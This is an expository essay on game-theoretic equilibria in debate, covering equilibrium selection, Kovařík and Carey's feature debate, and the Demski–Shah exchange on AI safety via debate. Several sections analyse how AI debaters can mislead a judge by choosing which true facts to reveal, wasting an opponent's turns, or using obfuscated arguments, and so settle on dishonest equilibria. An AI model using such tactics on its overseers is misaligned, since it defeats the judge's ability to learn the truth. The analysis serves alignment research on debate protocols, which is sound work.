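With two debaters and no ties, the order of moves depends only on who starts, because a debater who has just moved to a best response has no reason to move again until the other does. With more debaters, many orders are possible, and the order can affect whether they reach an equilibrium at all. Heinrich and colleagues studied games with randomly drawn payoffs. When players took turns in a fixed cycle, best responses led to an equilibrium in which no player randomises in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. When the next player was chosen at random, they led to one in almost all the large games that had one.

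The path a debate takes also depends on how good a reply each debater looks for. In the A/B example there is only one way to improve, but a debater with many possible positions may have dozens. Someone who accepts any improvement can take many more paths than someone who insists on the best. This choice can also affect whether the debaters reach an equilibrium at all. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) reports Amiet and colleagues' finding that in two-player games with many positions, players who take any improvement reliably reach an equilibrium if one exists, while players who always take the best one tend to cycle.

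Ties have a similar effect. In *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018), some players have many equally good ways to divide what they can spare among their neighbours, and they may pick any of them. Ties also arise when a judge finds two answers equally convincing. Suppose that agreement in the A/B example is worth only 1. At (A, B), Alice then gets 1 whether she stays or switches, and so does Bob. If debaters keep their answer unless another is strictly better, they stay at (A, B), which is now an equilibrium. If they sometimes switch between equally good answers, they can move from (A, B) to (B, B), back to (A, B), and then to (A, A), without either gaining or losing by their own move.

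Random timing can determine which equilibrium a debate reaches. With the original payoffs, suppose that Alice and Bob each reconsider with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of each other. Whenever they disagree, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them switches, after which they agree and stop. The chance that they still disagree after ten steps is therefore only 1 in 1,024, so they are very unlikely to keep swapping positions for long. But they are equally likely to end at (A, A) or (B, B), so nobody can predict which they will reach.

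Chance can also affect who argues and which arguments they use. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues represent a position as a list of propositions, each marked true or false. An argument rules out some of these lists, and a debater whose list is ruled out moves to one of the nearest remaining ones. The next debater to argue is chosen at random, and so is their argument if their strategy allows several valid ones. Two debates with the same opening positions and strategies can therefore leave the debaters with different beliefs. Something similar can happen in models of reflective equilibrium, where one person adjusts principles and judgements to fit each other.

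### Basins of attraction

Debaters can also reach different equilibria by starting from different positions. The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a given revising process ends at that equilibrium. If Alice always moves first in the A/B example, the basin of (B, B) contains (B, B) and (A, B), and the basin of (A, A) contains (A, A) and (B, A). If Bob always moves first, (A, B) and (B, A) switch basins.

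We can't say which basin a starting point is in without specifying how the debaters revise their positions. A fully specified process that involves no chance takes each starting point to only one outcome. So if one starting point can lead to several outcomes, either the process involves chance or we don't know which process the debaters are following.

This affects what we should conclude when two groups with the same evidence disagree. Suppose two juries hear the same trial and return opposite verdicts. If most members of one jury initially favoured guilt and most members of the other favoured innocence, the juries may have started in different basins. If their opening votes were identical, the difference may come from who spoke first, and the same jury might reach the other verdict if it started again. In that case, we can learn less about the evidence from a verdict than it seems.

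### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Theories of *equilibrium selection* are attempts to predict which of several equilibria the players will reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the best-known one in a 1988 book. To see how it works, we need a game whose equilibria differ in more than which player gets their preferred outcome. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use one with the following payoffs. Here Alice and Bob are again choosing a holiday. Alaska is worthless to anyone who goes there alone, but Bali is fairly pleasant even alone.

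| | Bob: Alaska | Bob: Bali |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Alice: Bali | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

As in the couple's earlier game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same place, whichever place it is. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if everyone does better in it than in the other one. Here, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one where both choose Alaska.

*Risk dominance* depends on how much a player loses by leaving each equilibrium while the other player stays. The loss is 4 for leaving Alaska and 6 for leaving Bali. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses, which gives 16 for Alaska and 36 for Bali. The equilibrium with the larger product, here Bali, is risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, we get the same result by asking what Alice should do if she thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either place. She gets 4 on average from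 Alaska and 5 from Bali, so she should choose Bali. She should choose Alaska only if she thinks Bob will choose it with a probability above 3/5.

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria conflict, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the A/B example. Alice prefers (A, A) and Bob prefers (B, B), so neither agreement is payoff dominant. At each agreement, one debater would lose 3 by leaving and the other would lose 1. The product of these losses is the same for both agreements, so neither is risk dominant.

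With these payoffs, people who can talk to each other can probably agree on Alaska. If Alice meant to choose Bali, she would want Bob to choose Bali too, so she has no reason to say falsely that she will choose Alaska. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talking doesn't always help. Suppose going to Bali alone were worth 7. Alice would then want Bob to choose Alaska whatever she planned to do, so Bob would learn nothing from hearing her recommend it. Debaters have the same difficulty when they gain from persuading someone of an answer they don't intend to defend.

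Real people don't follow either criterion closely. In the experiment described in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

### Rare mistakes

Another approach is to ask what happens over a very long time if people occasionally make mistakes. Peyton Young took this approach in 1993, as did Kandori, Mailath and Rob in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* the same year. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the share of time players spend there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. Often only one equilibrium is stochastically stable.

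In a crowd of 100 people with the holiday payoffs above, each person gives the best reply to what the others chose in the previous round, except that with a small probability ε they make a mistake. Suppose everyone is choosing Alaska. If fewer than 40 people choose Bali by mistake, everyone chooses Alaska in the next round, apart from those who make a new mistake. If 40 do, the crowd moves to Bali. Moving from Bali to Alaska takes 61 mistakes in the same round. The probabilities of these two moves are roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶¹. As ε shrinks, the second becomes negligible compared with the first, so the crowd spends nearly all its time at Bali. Bali is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the crowd is usually there because its basin of attraction is larger.

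*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) uses the same idea in a general form. Under its assumptions, finding the stochastically stable equilibrium only requires comparing how hard each equilibrium is to escape by the easiest route. A route is harder when it requires less likely mistakes.

For two debaters, the result depends on how much they remember. If Alice and Bob take turns and reply only to each other's latest choice, a single mistake is enough to move them from Alaska to Bali or back. Suppose instead that they play repeatedly and each replies to the other's last nine choices. If they are at Alaska and Bob mistakenly chooses Bali four times within nine rounds, Alice switches to Bali. If he makes those four mistakes in a row, both end up there. Moving from Bali to Alaska takes at least six mistakes. If Bob makes a mistake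 in one round out of ten on average, he has about a 0.8% chance of making four or more in a given nine rounds, and about a 0.006% chance of making six or more.

A large crowd may take a very long time to leave an equilibrium, because enough people have to make mistakes in the same round. Even if each of the 100 people made a mistake in one round out of ten, they would stay at Alaska for about 340 trillion rounds on average. Over any realistic period, their starting point matters far more than which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

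The prediction also depends on mistakes being about equally likely everywhere. Bergin and Lipman object that if mistakes are really experiments, people should experiment less when they are doing well. Someone at Alaska has the best payoff in the game, while someone at Bali might hope for better. Suppose the probability of a mistake is ε when Bali is the better reply and ε to the power α when Alaska is. With 100 people, the probability of leaving Alaska is then roughly ε to the power 40α, and the probability of leaving Bali is roughly ε⁶¹. If α is above 1.525, leaving Alaska is less likely, and Alaska becomes the stochastically stable equilibrium. Making mistakes half or a tenth as likely at Alaska would not change the limit, because a constant factor stops mattering as ε shrinks.

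Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes is also approximately the long-run outcome under some choice of small mistake rates. So unless we have a reason to expect particular mistake rates, rare mistakes don't rule out any equilibrium at which every player's choice is their only best response.

Even with equal mistake rates, other details can change which equilibrium is favoured. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes a model in which, for some payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable in smaller groups and the payoff-dominant one in larger groups. Greenwald (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*, notes that Young's result for games with two players and two choices relies on assumptions about how the players learn. Under a different rule, regret matching,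 players shift towards choices they regret not having made. She reports informally that in a game about two keyboard layouts, this rule led to Dvorak more often than to QWERTY, though both outcomes were possible.

Participants may not all settle on the same answer. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a population of groups with different attitudes to risk. Everyone choosing the same answer is always an equilibrium, but for some payoffs and risk attitudes there is also a polarised equilibrium, in which each group keeps to its own answer.

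### Why none of these rules selects for truth

Alaska and Bali could also be rival answers to a factual question, such as which place had more visitors last year. Payoff dominance would still select Alaska and risk dominance would still select Bali, whichever answer was true. With equal mistake rates, stochastic stability would also select Bali in the crowd of 100. The calculations use only the payoffs, how people revise and how often they make mistakes.

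Truth could affect the outcome through the payoffs. Suppose Alaska is the true answer and someone raises the reward for agreeing on it. Payoff dominance already selects Alaska, but risk dominance selects it only if the reward rises from 8 to more than 10, because someone who defends Alaska alone still gets nothing. A true answer that is unpleasant to defend alone therefore needs a large bonus. Whoever sets the bonus must already know which answer is true, so there is little need for the debate.

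Whether an answer is true could also affect how often people depart from it. If people who hold a false answer keep encountering facts that don't fit it, they may have doubts more often than those who hold the true one. Bergin and Lipman's calculation suggests that if people in the crowd of 100 depart from Bali 1% of the time, they must depart from Alaska less than about 0.09% of the time for Alaska to win in the long run. The true answer could win this way, but it would win because of those facts, and the crowd might have to wait even longer than before.

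Caring about the truth doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In the model by Handfield and colleagues, a debater can refuse to argue, which ends the debate for both. If Alice refuses, nothing Bob does makes any difference, so mutual refusal is an equilibrium. It appears at all four levels of concern for truth in their main comparison, and it leaves each debater with half of their beliefs correct on average. At the highest level, there is another equilibrium in which both argue in the way that is most effective at finding the truth. Handfield and colleagues choose between equilibria by first discarding strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Their imaginary planner then picks the most accurate equilibrium that remains. The planner needs to know only which ways of arguing lead to more accurate beliefs on average, which is much easier to know than whether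 the answer is Alaska or Bali.

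## Debates before a judge: one value, many optimal answers

When Alice and Bob both gain from agreeing, their payoffs can differ between equilibria, so they care which one they reach. In a contest before a judge, each debater's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. A debater with several equilibrium answers therefore has no reason to prefer one over another, even if one is true and the others are false.

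Kovařík and Carey study such contests with a model they call a debate game, which runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see the question and know everything relevant about the world.
2. They choose their answers at the same moment.
3. They take turns making arguments until the debate ends.
4. The judge checks one fact and gives each debater a score. One score is always the negative of the other.
5. The judge adopts the answer of the debater with the higher score, or picks at random if the scores are equal.

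The error of the debate is the distance between the adopted answer and the true one.

Once the answers are fixed, the debate is like chess, a zero-sum game in which the players take turns and see every move. Such a game has a *value*, the payoff the first debater gets when both play as well as possible. The debaters can work out this value for every pair of answers before they choose, and the resulting table is the *answer game*. If a coin toss decides who argues first and the judge treats both debaters alike, swapping the answers swaps the payoffs. The answer game is then symmetric and zero-sum, so its own value is zero. The holiday tables with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 are symmetric answer games.

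All of this assumes debaters who argue perfectly. Whether training produces such debaters is a separate matter.

### Equilibria that can be swapped

The couple who want to travel together have one equilibrium in Alaska and another in Bali. If Alice plays her part of the first and Bob plays his part of the second, they end up in different places, which isn't an equilibrium. This can't happen in a zero-sum game. Suppose that (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria, and let u be Alice's payoff, which Bob wants to keep low. Then

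u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′).

The first inequality holds because Alice can't gain by leaving a while Bob plays b. The second holds because Bob can't gain by leaving b′ while Alice plays a′. The same reasoning, starting from the other equilibrium, gives u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b), so all four payoffs are equal.

The pair (a, b′) is also an equilibrium. Against b′, a′ gives Alice the highest payoff she can get, and a gives her the same payoff. Against a, b holds her to the lowest payoff possible, and b′ does too.

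Alice and Bob therefore don't need to coordinate. Each can pick any optimal answer, and the pair will be an equilibrium even if the two answers contradict each other.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey analyse a simple case called *feature debate* to find out which answers are optimal. The world is a list of facts, each represented by a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on those facts, such as the probability that a passport will arrive in time. Each debater makes N arguments, each revealing one fact. The model leaves out lies about the facts because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. A debater can still mislead the judge by choosing which facts to reveal.

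The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly, with one exception. The judge ignores the fact that each debater picks facts to suit their own case. If the judge's final estimate is m, and the answers are a for Alice and b for Bob, Alice's payoff is

|m − b| − |m − a|.

Each debater gains by being closer than the other to the judge's estimate m, so the one who gave the higher answer wants m to be high and the other wants it to be low. Let L be the final estimate when the debater who wants it low speaks last, and H the final estimate when the other debater does. Speaking last never hurts in this model, so L is at most H. When the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those from L to H (Lemma 8 of the paper).

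Suppose that L is 0.3 and H is 0.7. Averaged over the two speaking orders, Alice's payoff is

½(|0.3 − b| + |0.7 − b|) − ½(|0.3 − a| + |0.7 − a|).

For any answer between 0.3 and 0.7, the two distances add up to 0.4. For an answer outside that interval, they add up to 0.4 plus twice its distance from the interval. So Alice's average payoff is simply the distance of Bob's answer from the interval minus the distance of hers. (The proof in the paper gives half this amount, a slip that doesn't affect the lemma.)

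If both debaters start at 0.2, each is 0.1 outside the interval and gets nothing. Alice then considers a new answer while Bob keeps his.

| Alice's new answer | Payoff if she speaks last | Payoff if Bob speaks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Every answer from 0.3 to 0.7 gives Alice a payoff of 0.1, the most she can get, so she has infinitely many best responses. Bob can then move to any answer in the same interval, which brings both payoffs back to zero. After one move each they are at equilibrium, perhaps with Alice at 0.3 and Bob at 0.7. If the true answer is 0.3, the error can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

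In the A/B example, the outcome depended on who revised first, but here the order doesn't affect which answers are best. Bob's answer raises or lowers Alice's payoff without changing which of her answers are best for her. His revisions therefore can't draw her into a cycle, and hearing his answer before choosing wouldn't help her. The outcome is still undetermined because the best answers are tied, and further revising can't break the tie.

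The selection rules from the previous section don't single out one equilibrium either. No equilibrium is payoff dominant, because they all give both debaters a payoff of zero. None is risk dominant, because a debater who switches from one optimal answer to another loses nothing.

A dislike of risk would narrow a debater's choice, and the choice would then depend on where the opponent started. If Bob starts at 0.2, Alice gets 0.1 by answering 0.3, whoever speaks last, while her payoff from answering 0.7 depends on who speaks last. If Bob starts at 0.8, the safe answer is 0.7 instead.

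Simply naming a winner, as Irving and colleagues proposed, doesn't remove the interval of optimal answers. Suppose the debater closer to the judge's final estimate wins. If both answers lie between 0.3 and 0.7, whoever speaks last wins, so each debater has an even chance. An answer outside the interval loses to the interval's nearest endpoint, whoever speaks last, so the optimal answers are the same as before.

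Fixing the speaking order can make the outcome worse. Kovařík and Carey note that if Bob always speaks second, his optimal strategy is to toss a coin between the two ends of the interval, while any mix of answers in the interval that averages to its midpoint is optimal for Alice. Suppose the truth is 0.5 and Alice says so. Bob says 0.3 or 0.7, moves the judge to that number because he speaks last, and wins by 0.2. The judge always ends up with a wrong answer, even though Alice gave the right one.

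### A judge who changes sides until the end

Some questions produce a very wide interval. One of Kovařík and Carey's examples uses *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when an odd number of statements are true. In a small version, three switches control a light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. All three are up, so the light is on and the true answer is 1. Each debater makes one argument, which can reveal the position of one switch or something irrelevant.

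Suppose the judge thinks each switch has a 1% chance of being up. Before the debate, the judge gives the light a 3% chance of being on. Learning that one switch is up raises this to 98%, and learning that a second is up lowers it to 1%. Whoever speaks last can therefore choose the verdict. If Alice has revealed a switch, Bob can reveal another to argue that the light is off, or mention something irrelevant to leave the judge thinking it is on. The optimal answers run from about 0.03 to 0.98. If the judge thought each switch was even less likely to be up, the optimal answers would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

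Now suppose the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The judge learns nothing about the light from seeing two switches, because the third is equally likely to reverse the result or leave it unchanged. The judge's estimate stays at 1/2, so 1/2 is the only optimal answer. This answer is off by 1/2, even though both debaters can see that the light is on.

Longer debates solve this problem. If each debater can make three arguments, either one can reveal all three switches, and the judge must reach the truth. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a feature debate is truth-promoting if each debater can reveal every relevant fact alone. If the debaters have even one argument fewer than this requires, the error can be as large as possible.

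### A single optimal answer can still be wrong

The interval also shrinks to a point when the facts are *independent evidence*, which means that, given the true state of affairs, learning one fact doesn't change how likely the others are. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by the same amount no matter which facts came before it. Each debater reveals the strongest facts for their own side, and the result is the same whoever goes first. So L equals H, and by the paper's Corollary 12 the answer game has only one equilibrium.

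Suppose the question is how likely Alice's passport is to arrive in time, and the judge begins with even odds. A promise from the passport office multiplies the odds by 8, and each of four reports of recent delays divides them by 4. Together the five facts give odds of 1 to 32, or a probability of 3%. The optimal answer depends on how many arguments each side can make.

| Arguments per side | Final odds | Only optimal answer |
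|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 to 32 | 3% |

When each debater gets one argument, both say 67% and neither can do better, but the true figure is 3%. A short debate favours the side with the single strongest argument, even if the other side has far more evidence in total. In general, the error comes from the evidence the debaters have not used. If the unused evidence on the two sides balances, the answer is right.

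A judge can sometimes work out how large this error could be. If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, no later fact can be stronger than the ones already heard. After one argument each, a judge who knows that only five facts matter can infer that each of the remaining three changes the odds by at most a factor of 8. But the true odds could still be anywhere between 1:256 and 1,024:1, a range too wide to be of much help.

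The error can be much larger when one side has more to prove. Suppose that a trip is possible only if three unlikely conditions all hold, and the judge gives each a 1% chance. Each debater can make two arguments. All three conditions hold, but Alice can establish only two of them, and Bob avoids mentioning the third. The judge still gives the trip a 1% chance, so both debaters should answer 0.01 even though the true answer is 1.

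A debater can also use up the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe a fact that seems to refute the honest debater's answer until a second, equally unlikely fact explains it away. The honest debater must spend an argument on that explanation, and a dishonest opponent may have many such distractions available, some of which take several arguments to answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest that debaters could save time by making broad claims that the opponent can challenge, but their model allows only single facts.

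### Swapping the speaking order as a test

The width of the interval affects how much a debater can gain by speaking second. By Corollary 11, if the debaters give optimal answers a and b, the second speaker gets |a − b|, which is 0.4 for answers of 0.3 and 0.7. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the speaking order as a simple check. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. With an interval of width 0.4, some optimal answer must be wrong by at least 0.2, wherever the truth lies.

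A small effect is much less informative, because if both debaters answer 0.5, neither gains from speaking last, however wide the interval is. Assigning them the answers 0 and 1 and holding the debate in both orders can avoid this. If they argue well, the judge's two final estimates are the two ends of the interval. But even two identical estimates can be wrong, as the passport example shows.

Irving and colleagues proposed a related test in which judges give their opinion at several points in a debate. If each new statement still persuades them at the end, they wrote, the method isn't working. They also suggested ways to correct an advantage for either speaker, such as having both speak at once, judging two debates with the speaking order reversed in the second, or giving one side extra points, as in Go. Extra points would make the contest fairer to the debaters, but the judge's belief would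 still depend on who spoke last.

### Must every equilibrium be honest?

The 2018 proposal rested on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in *all* Nash equilibria. This hope can fail in feature debate. If the truth is 0.3, a debater who answers 0.7 can do as well as an honest opponent while revealing only true facts.

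Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He defines a *defeater* as an explanation that shows a judge what is wrong with an argument, and he assumes that every bad argument has one, including every bad defeater. In his version of debate, the judge scores each reply as it comes. A debater who seems to refute the previous argument gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes neither gains nor loses points.

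In his example, someone asks two AI systems what to do with a $100 bill. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second then concedes. Each has gained 1 and lost 2.

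The penalty is larger than the reward to make conceding attractive. If Bob answers an honest argument with a convincing lie, he gains 1 at once, and Alice then exposes the lie unless the debate stops first, which happens with probability p. If the penalty were 1, the lie would earn him 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, so lying would always beat conceding. With a penalty of 2, the lie earns him 2p − 1 on average, which is negative if the debate is more likely to continue than to stop, in which case mutual honesty is an equilibrium.

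Demski pointed out that honesty may not be the only equilibrium. Honest arguments may also have convincing but false refutations. An honest argument is no safer than a dishonest one against an opponent who uses them, so debaters who expect dishonesty have no particular reason to be honest.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised several objections in the comments, including that the scoring rule can discourage a debater from refuting a lie. Suppose that Alice opens with a false claim. Bob can gain 1 by refuting it, but he loses 2 if she gives a convincing false reply. Refuting her is worthwhile only if the chance of such a reply is below one half. Otherwise he does better to concede, which leaves the lie unchallenged. If the judge only named a winner at the end, Bob would have nothing to lose by continuing to argue. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

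Shah also argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring makes honesty the only equilibrium if every chain of convincing replies ends within the length of the debate, because the honest side then always gets the last word. But if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest from dishonest play, and Shah wrote that no scoring rule that relies on the judge can then make honesty the only equilibrium.

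Demski then added a note to his post saying that if a dishonest debater can argue forever, there are bigger problems than the scoring. He conceded that he had little argument left for scoring that isn't zero-sum. He still didn't want to assume that convincing lies run out. He preferred to assume that they are harder to find during training, so a system that has learned to debate honestly might never discover how to lie well. He acknowledged that it would be difficult to gain confidence in this. Unlike the assumption that lies run out, this one is about which equilibrium training reaches, and dishonest equilibria may still exist under it.

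Shah also argued that Demski's assumptions would give every correct answer a supporting argument that a person could check step by step. As a counterexample, Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the answer is fish, no argument available today could establish it. Shah conceded that a debate wouldn't produce that answer, and said the honest reply would be that nobody can know.

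Both situations in this exchange have close counterparts in feature debate. When each debater can reveal every relevant fact, the debaters run out of arguments and the true answer wins. When the judge expects the switches to be down and there are too few turns to reveal every switch, the last speaker wins, and nearly every answer is optimal. Demski noticed the same weakness in the honest equilibrium. If the last word decides the winner, a debater with the worse answer still draws on average, so they lose nothing by choosing it.

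This possibility also matters for later work on AI debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires both debaters to be honest in the game's "global equilibrium", which it takes to mean that no dishonest answer should earn a higher reward. This explanation is weaker than the requirement, because it allows a dishonest answer to earn an equal reward. In the example with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, no answer earns more than the true one, 0.3, but 0.7 earns just as much. The paper also says that in older protocols a dishonest debater can force a draw with an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw the opponent can't find. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a strategy that always secures at least a draw is an equilibrium strategy, so such arguments would create dishonest equilibria.

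*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This still allows mistakes on a small fraction of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* tries to remove those mistakes by making honesty a dominant strategy on each question. Dominance excludes false answers only if honesty does strictly better than they do. In feature debate, 0.3 and 0.7 are both dominant in the weaker sense that each does at least as well as any other answer, whatever the opponent says.

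### When both debaters choose the same answer

Irving and colleagues let both debaters defend the same answer. Demski at first expected debaters who answer simultaneously to randomise, because a debater who gives the same answer as the opponent can't win. Shah expected both to be honest, and Demski then accepted that if a worse answer loses, both would rather draw by giving the best one. So when the judge prefers Hawaii to everywhere else, Alice and Bob both stay with Hawaii.

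Once they agree, though, they have little reason to argue. In feature debate, two debaters with the same answer both score zero whatever the judge ends up believing, so neither cares which facts come out. Their agreement can still be informative, because either debater could have switched to a different answer. In the example above, if both said 0.2, either could gain 0.1 by moving into the interval, but if both say 0.7 when the truth is 0.3, neither gains by switching to the truth. A judge who trusts them to play optimally can conclude that their answer lies in the interval, but can't tell how wide the interval is.

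In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), several AI systems commit to answers first, and a debate takes place only if the answers differ. The paper assumes a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which every agent's plan is a best response from each point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. A debate that never takes place can therefore still influence the answers. The other agents can safely agree on a false answer if a lone dissenter with the true answer would only draw the debate, but not if the dissenter would win it.

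Designers can guarantee a disagreement by assigning the debaters different answers, or by asking again until their answers differ. But if only one answer is true, at least one debater must then defend a false one. Demski's scoring rule avoids this by letting a debater concede at once. In the honest equilibrium, both sides do so whenever they have no true objection. But a debater who fears a dishonest reply may concede just as quickly, so a judge can't tell from a quick concession whether the answer is true.

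## Revision by evidence and argument, and what counts as settled

In the debates so far, Alice and Bob changed position because it helped them win, agree or stay close to each other. Suppose instead that each only wants an accurate belief. A position is now a probability that some claim is true, and each debater loses the squared distance between that probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The best response is then one's honest probability given everything one knows. Alice has no reason to move towards Bob just to be closer to him, but his statements may be evidence, so the two stop revising when neither can learn anything more from the other's statements.

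### Why honest debaters end up agreeing

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two such debaters must give a claim the same probability if two conditions hold. First, they must have the same *prior*, which means that they would give the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence. Second, their current probabilities for the claim must be *common knowledge*, which means that both debaters know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

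Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which this happens because one of them doesn't know that the other knows his probability.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that debaters can reach common knowledge by talking. If they share a prior and their private information can take only finitely many forms, they only have to keep announcing their current probabilities and revising them. They don't need to reveal their evidence.

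This example is based on one in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random. Alice learns whether it is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns whether it is in the range 1–4 or 5–8, or is 9. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The number is 1, and they discuss the claim that it is 3 or 4.

1. Alice says 1/3. She would have said 0 if her range were 7–9, so Bob rules out those numbers.
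2. Bob says 1/2, since the number could be 1, 2, 3 or 4. He would have said 0 if his range were 5–8, so Alice rules out everything above 4.
3. Alice says 1/3 again. If her range were 4–6, she would now know that the number was 4 and would say 1. Bob therefore rules out 4.
4. Bob says 1/3, and they agree.

Bob didn't change his mind when Alice first said 1/3, but he did when she repeated it, because by then she had heard his answer and still hadn't changed hers.

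The process has to end because there are finitely many possibilities and every informative announcement rules out at least one. Let S be the set of possibilities left when it ends. If the truth is in S, Alice must announce the same probability for the claim, a, whatever her private evidence, because otherwise her announcement would rule something out. Her probability for the claim given S is an average of the probabilities she might announce, which all equal a, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability given S is the number he announces, b. If they share a prior, their probabilities given S are the same, so a equals b and they agree. Debaters with different priors may have different probabilities given S, and they can then go on disagreeing forever.

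It also matters whether the number of possibilities is finite. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021) describes a case with infinitely many possibilities in which the debaters fully agree only after one infinite series of announcements has followed another.

Revision by evidence is a different process from compromise. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each see one of the two flips, picked at random, and don't know which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both start at 90% for a heads bias. When Alice says 90%, Bob infers that she also saw heads. If she saw the same flip, he has learned nothing new, but if she saw the other one, the probability should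 be 99%. Allowing for both cases, he moves to about 94%, and Alice then does the same.

Alice and Bob agreed from the start but still had something to learn from each other. Their final positions fell outside the range of their opening ones, which averaging can't produce. Pokharel and Dantu's language models also ended outside their opening range in many runs, though this alone doesn't show that they were reasoning like Alice and Bob.

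The reasoning quickly becomes too hard for people. According to the LessWrong post, a person who hears "70%" may have no idea what the speaker must have seen to say so, and the speaker then needs to share the observations themselves. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* examines a related idealisation, the standard models' assumption that every logical truth is common knowledge.

### Repeating oneself is not the same as being finished

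An observer who only hears the probabilities can't tell whether such a debate is over. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, for any number of steps, there is a case in which each debater repeats the same probability, different from the other's, until they agree at the last step. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite sequence of announcements could come from two honest and perfectly rational debaters. The only exceptions are sequences in which one debater claims to be certain, by saying 0 or 1, and the other doesn't immediately agree.

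In one of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's examples, both debaters twice put the probability of the claim at 1/4, then both put it at 3/4. After the first statement, each 1/4 rules out situations in which the speaker would have been certain that the claim was true or certain that it was false. The remaining situations eventually favour the claim. Someone who stopped listening after four statements would have reported a stable consensus on 1/4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare the final agreement to an equilibrium and the dialogue to the path that leads there, and conclude that "anything goes" along the path.

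### Two coins

Agreement can also come too early. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Each puts the probability that the coins match at 1/2, so they agree at once. Each would have said 1/2 whether their coin had landed heads or tails, so neither learns anything from the other's answer, and further rounds won't help. If each named the side they saw, both would know whether the coins match.

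The 1982 paper calls the end point of exchanging probabilities an *indirect communication equilibrium* and the end point of exchanging evidence a *direct communication equilibrium*. With the coins, the indirect equilibrium is 1/2 and the direct one is 0 or 1. The light with three switches has the same structure when each switch is equally likely to be up or down.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1 the exchange reaches the direct equilibrium in a single step. For example, if both coins land heads 51% of the time, Alice says 51% when she sees heads and 49% when she sees tails, so Bob can tell which she saw. But this works only if the debaters state exact probabilities and trust small differences. If Alice rounds both numbers to "about half", Bob learns nothing about her coin, just as with fair coins. The problem is therefore probably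 much more common in real discussions than under the theorem's assumptions.

The coins are difficult because neither coin alone is evidence about the answer. The opposite case is evidence that is independent given the answer, like the independent facts in feature debate. Suppose the odds start even, Alice's evidence multiplies them by 4, and Bob's divides them by 2. Alice says 80%. Bob works out her factor of 4, combines it with his own evidence and says 67%, the same answer they would have reached by pooling everything. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves that one round is always enough for evidence of this kind. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) shows that any group that reaches agreement on such evidence uses it optimally, however its members communicated, and that the chance of the group making the wrong choice falls exponentially as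 the group grows.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

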